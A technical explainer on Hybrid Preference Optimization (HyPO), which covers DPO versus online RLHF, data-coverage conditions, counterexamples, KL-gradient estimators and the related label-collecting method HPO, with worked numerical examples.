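# HyPO: offline preference training with a KL penalty on fresh samples

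## Preference fine-tuning with and without fresh samples

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements of its answers. Song, Swamy and colleagues described it in *The Importance of Online Data*, which they released as a preprint in June 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year. Methods that train only on a fixed set of judged answers need little computation, but they let the model drift towards answers that the set does not contain. HyPO keeps the fixed set and adds a penalty for drift, measured on fresh answers that the model generates during training and that nobody has to judge.

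### The shared objective

Given a prompt x, a language model produces a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the token probabilities. A model treated as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy. Preference fine-tuning starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a pre-trained model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

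The human input is a set of labelled examples, each containing a prompt, a response y⁺ that a person preferred, and a response y⁻ that the person rejected. In the textbook procedure, π_ref generates both responses. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from another model.

To turn these choices into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes a hidden reward r∗(x,y) for every response and sets

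p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r∗(x,y₁) / [exp r∗(x,y₁) + exp r∗(x,y₂)] = σ( r∗(x,y₁) − r∗(x,y₂) ),

where ≻ means "preferred to" and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of one point in reward gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding the same constant to every response to a prompt changes no preference.

A single reward cannot represent circular preferences, and a group can have circular preferences even when none of its members does. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give an example of three annotators, each with a consistent ranking, who as a group prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁, each by two to one. Song and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur, an assumption shared by most of the theory.

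The goal is then a policy that earns high reward without straying far from where it started:

J(π) = E[ r∗(x,y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

with prompts x drawn from a fixed distribution and responses y drawn from π. The constant β > 0 sets the price of straying. The penalty has two jobs. It keeps the policy in the region where a reward estimated from limited data is still accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

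KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is not symmetric, and much of what follows depends on which way round it stands:

reverse KL: KL(π‖π_ref) = average of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] over y drawn from π

forward KL: KL(π_ref‖π) = average of log[ π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) ] over y drawn from π_ref

(Terminology varies, and Zeng and colleagues call KL(π‖π_ref) "forward" KL.) Nobody can compute either average exactly for a language model because there are too many possible responses. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are already some 16 billion possible responses of two tokens. In practice, researchers sample responses and average the log ratio over them. For reverse KL, the samples have to come from the policy being trained, which changes at every step.

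Draws from the reference policy can miss a response that training has made common. Suppose π_ref gives one odd response a probability of 1 in 10,000, and training raises that to one half, roughly halving the probability of every other response. The reverse KL is about 3.9, and the forward KL is about 0.69. If the odd response had started at one in a million, the reverse KL would rise to 6.2, while the forward KL would stay near 0.69. A thousand draws from π_ref would most likely not include the odd response. One could in principle reweight those draws to imitate draws from π, but reweighting can't account for a response missing from the sample.

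### Two routes to the objective

Online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) optimizes the objective in two stages. First, the developer fits a reward model r̂ to the labelled pairs by maximizing the average of log σ( r̂(x,y⁺) − r̂(x,y⁻) ). The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

Training then repeats a loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from each score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then makes responses with high adjusted scores more likely. The subtracted term, averaged over the batch, estimates β times the reverse KL, so the penalty applies to the responses the policy currently generates.

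"Online" here means that the responses are generated during training. People judged only the original pairs, and the reward model scores the new responses. Generating text inside the training loop is slow, and PPO usually keeps a reward model and a value network in memory alongside the policy.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the loop. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that for any reward r the best policy has a closed form:

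π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula holds because the objective for a single prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π_r.

The formula is of little direct use, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But it can be solved for the reward, and Bradley–Terry needs only a difference of rewards:

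r(x,y) = β log[ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) = β log[ π_r(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π_r(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ]

The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the trainable policy π in place of π_r, gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −E log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ),

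averaged over the labelled pairs. This is ordinary classification. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) does the work of a reward model, and the literature calls it the implicit reward. Each training step pushes up the log-probability of y⁺ relative to that of y⁻, with more force on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks the wrong way. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, and Song and colleagues note that the probabilities of both responses can fall during training.

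The loss contains π(y|x) only for responses in the dataset, so no term measures what the policy would generate when sampled. The derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, but in the loss that penalty appears only as ratios of π to π_ref on those responses.

A toy case in Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, shows how much freedom this leaves. There are three possible responses. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of one half each and never produces y₃, and the dataset is a single pair in which y₁ was preferred to y₂. If the trained policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). Any policy with b = 0 and a above zero minimizes this loss, including one that gives y₁ a probability of 0.1 and the remaining 0.9 to y₃, which was never judged. With a finite reward, the optimal policy for online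 RLHF gives y₃ a probability of zero, because it multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by a finite factor.

### Coverage

The toy case is extreme because one response has probability zero. More generally, coverage is how well one distribution of responses represents another, measured here by the largest ratio of their probabilities. In the earlier example, the odd response went from a probability of 1 in 10,000 under π_ref to one half under π, a ratio of 5,000. Data drawn from π_ref would fairly represent what the trained policy does if the ratio were no more than 2 or 3 for any response, but a ratio of 5,000 means that the data barely represents at least one of the policy's responses.

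When the ratio is large, a method can fit its data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the responses it has made common. Suppose the learned reward is exact for every response except the odd one, where it is 10 points too high. The average squared error is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 over draws from π_ref and 0.5 × 100 = 50 over draws from the trained policy, which is larger by the same factor of 5,000.

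Song and colleagues take the simplest setting, in which the pairs come from π_ref itself. The ratio π/π_ref then measures both the quality of the data and the distance from the starting point. With a reused public dataset, these are separate quantities. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" in a related sense, to mean the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses.

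### The dispute over equivalence

Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". In their tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO. If this result held generally, sampling fresh responses during training would add computation without improving results.

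Within about a year, other comparisons disagreed. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in every test they ran, from dialogue to competitive programming. On one dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss function throughout (IPO, a close relative of DPO's) and varied only where the responses came from. On four datasets, the online version generally won more comparisons at the same KL from the starting model. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported complementary benefits from sampling from the current policy and from lowering the probability of rejected responses, which DPO does. These researchers, who include four of the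 DPO paper's six authors, also write that the methods would reach the same policy only with full data coverage and unlimited computation.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), DPO repeated on freshly sampled and labelled responses still consistently beats DPO on a fixed dataset.

This result seems odd, because both routes begin with the same human labels and sampling from one's own model adds no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that passing the labels through a reward model can only lose information. It also proves that, under idealised assumptions, the two routes have the same optima regardless of coverage, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.

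RLHF and DPO are equivalent only under certain conditions, and theoretical work since 2024 has mostly examined those conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, the two methods perform equally well when the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the true optimum. RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy cannot do so, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model cannot.

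*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the condition on the reference policy instead. It argues that the equivalence fails when π_ref favours rejected responses so heavily that even the RLHF optimum ranks them first. This is less convincing as a difference between the two methods, because the substitution in DPO's derivation holds whichever response the optimum ranks higher, and a policy that matched the preference probabilities on all pairs would be the RLHF optimum in either case. Staying close to a bad reference policy harms both methods. But the paper is right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still ranks the rejected response first, and that the training signal weakens before the order flips.

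In their own 2024 diagnosis, Song and colleagues point out that the "folklore" of equivalence, as they call it, usually assumes that DPO's implicit reward matches the true reward for every prompt and response. But supervised learning achieves at best a small average error on the distribution the data came from, which guarantees little, as the odd response above shows.

Song and colleagues also thought the existing counterexample, a toy case from Xu and colleagues, was too easy. It requires y₁ to beat y₂ every time, which under Bradley–Terry means an infinite difference in reward, and it lets the learned reward be arbitrarily wrong. Song and colleagues therefore kept the true reward bounded, assumed that both approaches have the same small average error on data from π_ref, and worked out how much coverage each one needs.

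## Why DPO needs broader data coverage than online RLHF

A guarantee for DPO or online RLHF must show that a small reward error on the data leads to only a small loss of performance for the trained policy. The size of that loss depends on how well the data covers the relevant responses, and Song and colleagues define two forms of this coverage condition, one strong and one weak.

### Two coverage conditions

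Global coverage holds with constant C_glo if, for every policy π, every prompt x that can occur and every response y,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo,

where 0/0 counts as 0. "Every policy" includes one that always gives the same response y, and for that policy the ratio is 1/π_ref(y|x). So π_ref must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C_glo.

Local KL-ball coverage requires the same inequality, with a constant C_local, only for policies whose reverse KL from π_ref, averaged over prompts, is at most ε_KL. C_local grows with ε_KL and never exceeds C_glo. Later theoretical work uses the local condition, and *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) adds a version for forward KL.

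Both methods get the same assumption about learning. Over responses drawn from π_ref, the learned reward r̂ has a small average squared error:

E[ (r̂(x,y) − r∗(x,y))² ] ≤ ε.

For RLHF, r̂ is the reward model. For DPO, it is the implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt. The assumption requires more than preference data can establish, because preferences determine rewards only up to such a constant, and the assumption needs the constant to be nearly right too.

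### The counterexample

Global coverage fails if π_ref assigns zero probability to some response. Song and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.1) that some policy then satisfies the learning assumption but still has J = −∞. An example with one prompt and three responses is enough to prove this.

With β = 1, π_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and rewards of 1 for y₁ and 0 for y₂, the closed-form optimum is (0.731, 0.269, 0). Multiplying its first two probabilities by 0.905 and giving the remainder to y₃ produces (0.662, 0.243, 0.095).

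The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities. That ratio is e for both policies, so they have the same loss. The second policy's implicit reward is too low by about 0.1 on y₁ and y₂, an average squared error of 0.01. But this policy produces a response that π_ref never produces, so its reverse KL is infinite.

The learning assumption keeps y₃ down to 0.095 here. The loss alone would allow 0.9, as in the earlier toy case from Xu and colleagues.

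IPO, which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error, fails in the same way. Even with unlimited data, the exact minimum of its loss determines only the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s and does not constrain the probability of y₃.

A probability of exactly zero is unrealistic for a language model, so suppose that π_ref assigns y₃ a probability of one in a million. The reverse KL of the bad policy is then about 1.10, compared with 0.11 for the optimum. If y₃ has a reward of 0, the bad policy scores J = −0.44, while the optimum scores 0.62 and π_ref scores 0.5, so training has made the model worse. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would have about a 2% chance of containing y₃.

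A small average error doesn't guarantee a small forward KL either. Song and colleagues consider a response with probability 1/n⁴ under π_ref whose implicit reward is too high by n. The average squared error is only 1/n², but the forward KL is roughly n/β − 4 log n. With n = 100 and β = 1, the average squared error is 0.0001 and the forward KL is around 80.

These existence results show that a policy can have a small error on the data and still be terrible. They do not establish whether gradient descent starting from π_ref would ever reach such a policy. Song and colleagues say their analysis is purely statistical and does not cover optimization.

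### The two guarantees

When global coverage does hold, DPO has a guarantee (Theorem 4.1):

J(π∗) − J(π_DPO) = O( C_glo √ε ).

The proof starts from the fact that the trained policy π̂ is the exact optimum for its own learned reward r̂. If r̂ replaces r∗ in the objective, π̂ therefore scores at least as well as π∗. Comparing the two versions of the objective cancels the KL terms and leaves

J(π∗) − J(π̂) ≤ E[ (r∗ − r̂)(x,y₁) − (r∗ − r̂)(x,y₂) ],

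with y₁ drawn from π∗ and y₂ from π̂. Only reward errors on these two policies' responses matter.

An average is never larger than the root of the average square, so the next step squares the bracket. The proof then switches to responses drawn from π_ref, where the learning assumption applies. Each of the two draws costs a factor of at most C_glo, so the average square grows by at most C_glo², and taking the root gives C_glo √ε up to a constant. (Handling the two responses separately would improve C_glo to its square root, and the same trick works for RLHF.)

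For RLHF, Song and colleagues add one assumption: the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy satisfies log(π/π_ref) = r̂/β − log Z. The first term is at most R′/β. Z is an average of exp(r̂/β), so log Z is at least −R′/β. Hence (Lemma 4.1)

KL(π_RLHF‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The trained policy therefore lies inside a KL ball of known size, as does π∗ if the true reward obeys the same bound. The rest of the proof goes through with C_local in place of C_glo (Theorem 4.2):

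J(π∗) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ O( C_local √ε ).

In the three-response example with π_ref(y₃) = 0, C_glo is infinite, but C_local is only 2 because any policy with finite reverse KL must assign zero probability to y₃.

### How much of the separation survives

The argument assumes bounded rewards only for RLHF, which seems to give it an unfair advantage. Song and colleagues concede that without the bound, RLHF could fail on the same example, because a large enough learned reward for y₃ would shift the whole policy to that response. They defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize reward-model scores, so the policy is trained only on bounded rewards. DPO's implicit reward is a log ratio of probabilities, which has no natural upper bound for responses outside the data.

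The proof of Theorem 4.2 relies on the policy being the exact optimum for a bounded reward, and doesn't use fresh samples. The guarantee would also hold for a DPO policy whose implicit reward stayed within the same bound on every response. Fresh samples matter in practice because RLHF uses them to get close to that optimum.

A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, so every response has nonzero probability and C_glo is finite. But C_glo is at least as large as the number of possible responses, because their probabilities under π_ref sum to one. For responses of 50 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, that is about 10²⁵⁵, and a bound that large is useless. The softmax also rules out the infinite KL in the counterexample. The argument then only compares two upper bounds, and a larger upper bound does not prove a larger error.

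The local constant can be enormous too. With β = 0.05 and R′ = 1, Lemma 4.1 allows a reverse KL of 40 and ratios near e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁷. The ratio can be large even when the KL limit is small. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 1 and R′ = 1, the limit is 2. A policy that gives y₃ a probability of 0.15 stays within it, with a reverse KL of about 1.65, but has a ratio of 150,000. C_local is therefore not far below C_glo, which is a million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be exponentially large inside the ball, but they assume that C_local is reasonably small.

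The RLHF policy never gets near such ratios. The proof of Lemma 4.1 bounds log(π/π_ref) for each response separately, so no ratio in this example can exceed e², or about 7.4. Bounded rewards protect RLHF much more than staying within the KL ball does. The contrast with DPO is therefore narrower: RLHF with clipped rewards has a ceiling of e^(2R′/β) on every ratio, while the DPO loss imposes no ceiling.

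Both guarantees also depend on the labelled responses coming from π_ref. With a reused public dataset, keeping the policy close to π_ref is not enough, because the dataset may cover π_ref's responses poorly.

### Covering only the best policy

Ideally, a method would need good data only on the responses that the optimal policy gives. Theorists call this condition single-policy coverage. Methods that need only this much usually rely on pessimism, which means judging a response by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, so that missing data counts against it. Song and colleagues cite an algorithm that learns from preferences under this condition but is computationally intractable. They conjecture that single-policy coverage isn't enough for ordinary KL-regularized RLHF, because a modest KL still permits exponentially large ratios.

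Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) support that view in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and propose a replacement penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Up to constants, this divergence is the average of π/π_ref over responses from π, whereas the reverse KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the earlier example of the odd response, lowering its starting probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 raised the reverse KL only from 3.9 to 6.2, but it raises the chi-squared average from about 2,500 to 250,000. This average is the right quantity to penalize because it limits how much a reward error measured under π_ref can grow under π.

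χPO changes DPO by replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clipping the resulting difference between the two responses. It keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can drive probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the substitution DPO relies on. If rewards span a range R_max, the largest π/π_ref in the optimal policy is of order 1 + R_max/β under χPO's penalty, whereas a KL penalty allows ratios up to exp(R_max/β). With a range of 2 and β = 0.05, these values are about 41 and e⁴⁰.

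Huang and colleagues measure success by expected reward, without subtracting a KL penalty, and treat β as a setting to tune. They construct a case in which χPO's shortfall in reward shrinks like 1/√n with n labelled pairs, while DPO's shrinks like 1/log n even with the best β. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many pairs with χPO, but with DPO it takes the square of the original number, so 1,000 pairs would become a million.

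On a summarization task, χPO and DPO had similar win rates, 56.5% and 55.8%, at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass through the data. After four passes, χPO's win rate fell to 48.0% and DPO's to 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and one pass, χPO's win rate was 50.6% and DPO's was 14.7%.

χPO needs no fresh samples, so broad data and online sampling are not the only ways out. Its loss still contains only labelled responses, though, and its guarantee assumes bounded implicit rewards for every policy and response under consideration. That is much the same concession that Song and colleagues made to RLHF alone.

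Two theory papers support the same conclusion. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) lists fast learning rates for reverse KL without pessimism that either require coverage of all policies or include a factor exponential in the inverse of the KL coefficient. With pessimism, coverage of a single policy is enough, and the dependence on that inverse is polynomial. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) addresses the conjecture with an instance where the method without pessimism fails under single-policy coverage, although the learner observes rewards directly rather than preferences.

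### Trouble inside the labelled pairs

Coverage is about responses that the data leave out. The "conditional equivalence" result of Yang and colleagues is about the pairs that the data contain. Their condition for DPO and RLHF to share an objective is that, for every labelled pair,

log[ π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] > −[ r∗(x,y⁺) − r∗(x,y⁻) ] / β.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. The reward term on the right had an average magnitude of only 0.20, while the log ratio on the left had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in response length, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole response.

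The earlier objection about DPO's substitution is conceded in an appendix. The proof that the condition is necessary has a further flaw. It tilts the RLHF optimum further towards y⁺ and shows that the DPO loss falls, but the loss falls only because the proof counts each pair in one order. Under Bradley–Terry, a response whose reward is one point higher still loses 27% of its comparisons, and when the loss includes those reversed labels, tilting further raises it. The same argument would also wrongly rule out equivalence for pairs that meet the condition.

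A related problem is that many datasets label each pair only once, so the reversed labels never appear. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses widens, however wide it already is. This happens with both good and bad reference policies.

Yang and colleagues also tested bad reference policies, which they made by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. With these policies, DPO won 15% to 17% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length. Their variant of DPO, which adds a margin that the preferred response has to clear, won 24% to 28%. A poor reference policy hurts DPO, but the test did not include RLHF, so it does not show that RLHF would have done better.

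### When raising an unseen response is right

In the counterexample, DPO fails by moving probability to an unseen response. But DPO often improves a model even as the probabilities of both responses in its training pairs fall, so that probability must be moving to good responses outside the pairs. Song and colleagues explain this by assuming that responses share features, so data on some responses provides information about others (Proposition 6.1).

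Give three responses the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and let the reward be a weighted sum of the features with weights (1, 10). The rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The reference policy is uniform, and the labelled pairs contain only y₁ and y₂. (Both published versions of the example print the weights as (10, 1), which would make y₃ the worst response and reverse the result.)

With enough labels, DPO learns that y₂ beats y₁ by 4.5 points. Moving from y₁ to y₂ shifts half a unit from the first feature to the second, so shifting a full unit, as y₃ does, must add 9 points. With β = 1, the trained policy is about (0.0001, 0.011, 0.989). Training has correctly lowered the probability of the preferred response y₂ from one third to about 1% and raised that of the unseen y₃ from one third to 99%.

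This dataset does not cover y₃ at all if coverage is measured by the ratio of probabilities. A feature-based measure depends instead on whether the data vary in every direction that matters. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common in the data, this measure is 2 for each of them and 10 for y₃, so the data cover y₃ less well but adequately. Counting responses one by one therefore overstates how much data a model that generalizes needs.

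Song and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features, and 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from the first 50 responses. Both DPO and online RLHF lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses and raised the log-probability of the best response, which was not in the data.

Song and colleagues then removed the shared features. They gave 500 unrelated responses random rewards between −10 and 10 and drew 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 250. The average probability of the other 250 still rose during DPO training. The pairs held no information about which of those responses were good, so DPO raised their probability regardless of quality.

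## How HyPO works, and how it differs from methods that label new responses

Song and colleagues start from an idealized version of DPO. Before training, the developer would go through every policy the network can represent and discard those with a reverse KL above 2R′/β, the limit that bounded rewards guarantee for online RLHF. DPO would then choose among the rest. Nobody can list the policies of a language model, so they turn the filter into a constraint:

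maximize ℓ_DPO(π) subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β,

where ℓ_DPO is the DPO log-likelihood, the negative of the DPO loss. HyPO has no reward model, so the value of the reward bound R′ is unknown. The practical method therefore replaces the constraint with a penalty:

maximize ℓ_DPO(π) − λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

The developer sets λ > 0 by hand. Song and colleagues call the constrained and penalized problems equivalent, citing the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. A policy that solves the penalized problem always fits the labels at least as well as any policy with the same or a smaller KL. The converse, that a policy solving the constrained problem also solves the penalized one for some λ, generally requires a convex problem, and training a neural network is not convex.

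### One training step

Each step of HyPO combines a batch of old labelled pairs with a batch of new unlabelled responses:

1. Draw labelled pairs (x, y⁺, y⁻) from the dataset and compute ℓ_DPO on them.
2. Draw prompts from the same dataset and generate responses to them with the current policy.
3. For each new response, compute log π(y|x) and log π_ref(y|x), and add up ℓ_KL = Σ log π(y|x) · sg( log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] ).
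4. Move the network's weights along the gradient of ℓ_DPO − λ ℓ_KL.

The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that the training software treats the bracketed expression as a constant. Each step samples from the latest policy, so the penalty reflects the policy's current behavior. HyPO keeps only the policy and π_ref in memory, as DPO does, and most of the computation it adds is for generating text.

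### The gradient of the penalty

The form of ℓ_KL looks odd, and its value is not an estimate of the KL. Only its gradient matters. For one prompt,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ].

The trainable policy appears twice in each term, once in front of the logarithm and once inside it. The product rule gives

∇KL = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x).

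The last sum equals Σ_y ∇π(y|x), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the remaining sum is an average over the policy's own responses:

∇KL = E[ log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] · ∇log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

Each sampled response gets a weight equal to its log ratio. A training step lowers the probability of responses that are more likely under the policy than under π_ref, and raises the probability of those that are less likely. Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the average update, because the average of ∇log π is zero.

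Averaging log(π/π_ref) over the samples and letting the software differentiate that average gives the wrong gradient for the KL penalty. The software treats the sampled responses as fixed data, so it returns the average of ∇log π, which is zero in expectation. The penalty then adds noise to training without pulling π towards π_ref.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that several open-source projects and papers differentiate KL estimates directly. In a small test where the only goal was to minimize the KL, this method let the KL rise, probably because the noise moved the policy at random. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Training became unstable at two of four penalty strengths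 for one model and at three of four for the other. Using the same log ratio as a fixed penalty on the reward, which gives the correct gradient, kept training stable.

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, takes the gradient of a different estimate, log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1. The average of this estimate is also the reverse KL, but Tang and Munos show that for a single choice its average gradient is that of the forward KL. The difference is large for the odd response discussed earlier, whose probability rose from 1 in 10,000 to one half. The correct gradient gives that response a weight 9.2 higher than the other responses get, while GRPO's gives it a weight only 2.0 higher. If the response had started at 1 in a million, the gap would be 13.8 with the correct gradient and still 2.0 with GRPO's.

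A third estimate, half the square of the log ratio, is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is correct on average, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also explains. This gradient is the same as the one from HyPO's stop-gradient formula.

Tang and Munos describe another error, in which some programs compute a separate KL gradient for each token and add them up. This misses the effect of an early token on later ones. For example, a strange first word can lead the model into text that π_ref would hardly ever produce. HyPO accounts for this effect by using the log ratio of the whole response as the weight for every token, but this adds noise.

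### Two responses per prompt

The log ratio of a long response can be large, and multiplying gradients by large numbers makes the estimate noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each weight, which leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on that weight's response. Tang and Munos note that the KL would be a nearly ideal baseline, but its exact value is unknown.

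HyPO generates two responses per prompt and uses each one's log ratio as the baseline for the other. This is the "leave-one-out" baseline with two samples. If the log ratios are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the gradient estimate for the prompt is

½ (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) · [ ∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x) ].

*Back to Basics* (2024) derives the same form for reward scores and notes that it resembles contrastive losses, which raise the probability of one response and lower that of another. HyPO's penalty treats the response with the smaller log ratio as the preferred one. This ratio is computed from the two models' probabilities, so the comparison needs no human judge.

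### What the penalty changes

In the three-response counterexample, DPO does not distinguish the optimal policy from a bad one that gives the unseen response y₃ a probability of 0.095. The bad policy's reverse KL is infinite, so a KL penalty with any weight λ above zero separates the two.

The penalty also works when π_ref gives y₃ a probability of one in a million. The bad policy produces y₃ in roughly one response in ten, so fresh samples soon include it. If the two samples for a prompt are y₃ and y₁, their log ratios are 11.5 and 0.3, and the update lowers y₃'s probability and raises y₁'s with a weight of 5.6. Because the DPO term does not depend on y₃'s probability in this example, even a tiny λ returns that probability to about one in a million at the exact optimum.

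The protection has a price. DPO's derivation already includes one charge for drift, set by β, and HyPO adds a second charge that also falls on the responses the data covers. Suppose all the labelled pairs compare y₁ with y₂, and let δ be the log of π(y₁)/π(y₂). With β = 1 and unlimited labels, the best δ satisfies

σ(δ) − σ(1) + λ · σ(δ) · σ(−δ) · δ = 0.

Without the penalty, δ is 1, the true difference in reward. Setting λ = 0.1 lowers δ to about 0.91 and the probability of y₁ from 0.731 to 0.712. This reduces J by less than 0.001, whereas the bad policy's J is about 1.06 below the optimum, so a small λ is worth using in this example.

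But the penalty applies to useful drift as well as harmful drift. In the earlier example with shared features, DPO rightly favoured an unseen response, and HyPO would penalise that shift too.

### The guarantee for the constrained version

Song and colleagues prove (Theorem D.1) that

J(π∗) − J(π_HyPO) ≤ O( C_local √ε ),

where ε is the average squared error in the reward differences between pairs of responses drawn from π_ref. C_local is the local coverage constant for policies with a reverse KL of at most 2R′/β. This matches the guarantee for online RLHF, and the proof is nearly the same, except that the bound on the KL comes directly from the constraint instead of from bounded rewards.

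The theorem applies to the constrained problem, not to the algorithm with a hand-set λ. The algorithm does not check whether the KL stays below 2R′/β, and the theorem does not account for the error the penalty introduces.

The constraint can also be too weak to rule out a bad policy. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 1 and R′ = 1, the limit is 2, so the bad policy, with a KL of 1.10, satisfies it. That policy has the same DPO loss as the optimum, so the constrained problem doesn't distinguish between them. The theorem still holds, but only because C_local is enormous here. The penalized algorithm does better than the theorem guarantees in this case because its penalty also applies to drift within the limit.

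### Collecting new labels

HyPO, developed by Song and colleagues, needs no new labels from people. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as "essentially an offline DPO regularized by unlabeled online data". That paper introduces a method with almost the same name, HPO, which does collect new labels but uses old labelled data to reduce the number that online learning needs.

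In each of T rounds, HPO draws a prompt and generates two responses, one from the current policy and one from a sampling policy built from the policies of earlier rounds. A person says which response is better, and the pair joins a growing set of new labels. The program then draws γ pairs at random from the old dataset and fits the next policy to the old and new pairs together, using the DPO loss plus an extra term:

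α · Σ log π(y|x), summed over fresh responses from the sampling policy.

Minimizing this term lowers the probability of responses that the sampling policy already produces and raises the probability of responses that the method has tried less. Theorists call this optimism because it treats untested options as promising. Unlike HPO's term, HyPO's penalty pulls the policy back towards π_ref. HPO can risk trying unfamiliar responses because a bad one is likely to lose its next comparison, and the following policy will learn from that.

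The number γ sets how much the old data influences training. With γ = 0, HPO becomes XPO, an existing purely online method. If γ is too large, the policy stays tied to the old data and exploration suffers, while a γ that is too small wastes information in that data.

The main theoretical claim concerns rewards that are linear in d features. Let d_hyb be the number of directions in feature space that the old data barely covers. With γ of order T, Bose and colleagues give an upper bound on HPO's shortfall in J of order √(d · d_hyb/T), omitting logarithms and a factor that depends on the size of the rewards. For any purely online or purely offline method with T labels, they give a worst-case lower bound of order √(d²/T). If d = 100 and d_hyb = 10, then d · d_hyb is 1,000 and d² is 10,000, so HPO would need about a tenth as many new labels for the same shortfall. The omitted reward factor, R_max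 · e^(2R_max) for total rewards between 0 and R_max, could cancel that saving. At R_max = 1 it is 7.4, and the number of labels grows with its square, or about 55 times.

A more serious problem is that the upper bound and the online lower bound cannot both hold as stated for large d. An online learner could use its first T labels on well-spread pairs of its own choosing, treat them as old data, and then run HPO for T more rounds. Almost no directions would remain uncovered, so the upper bound would be of order √(d/T), far below the online lower bound for the same 2T labels.

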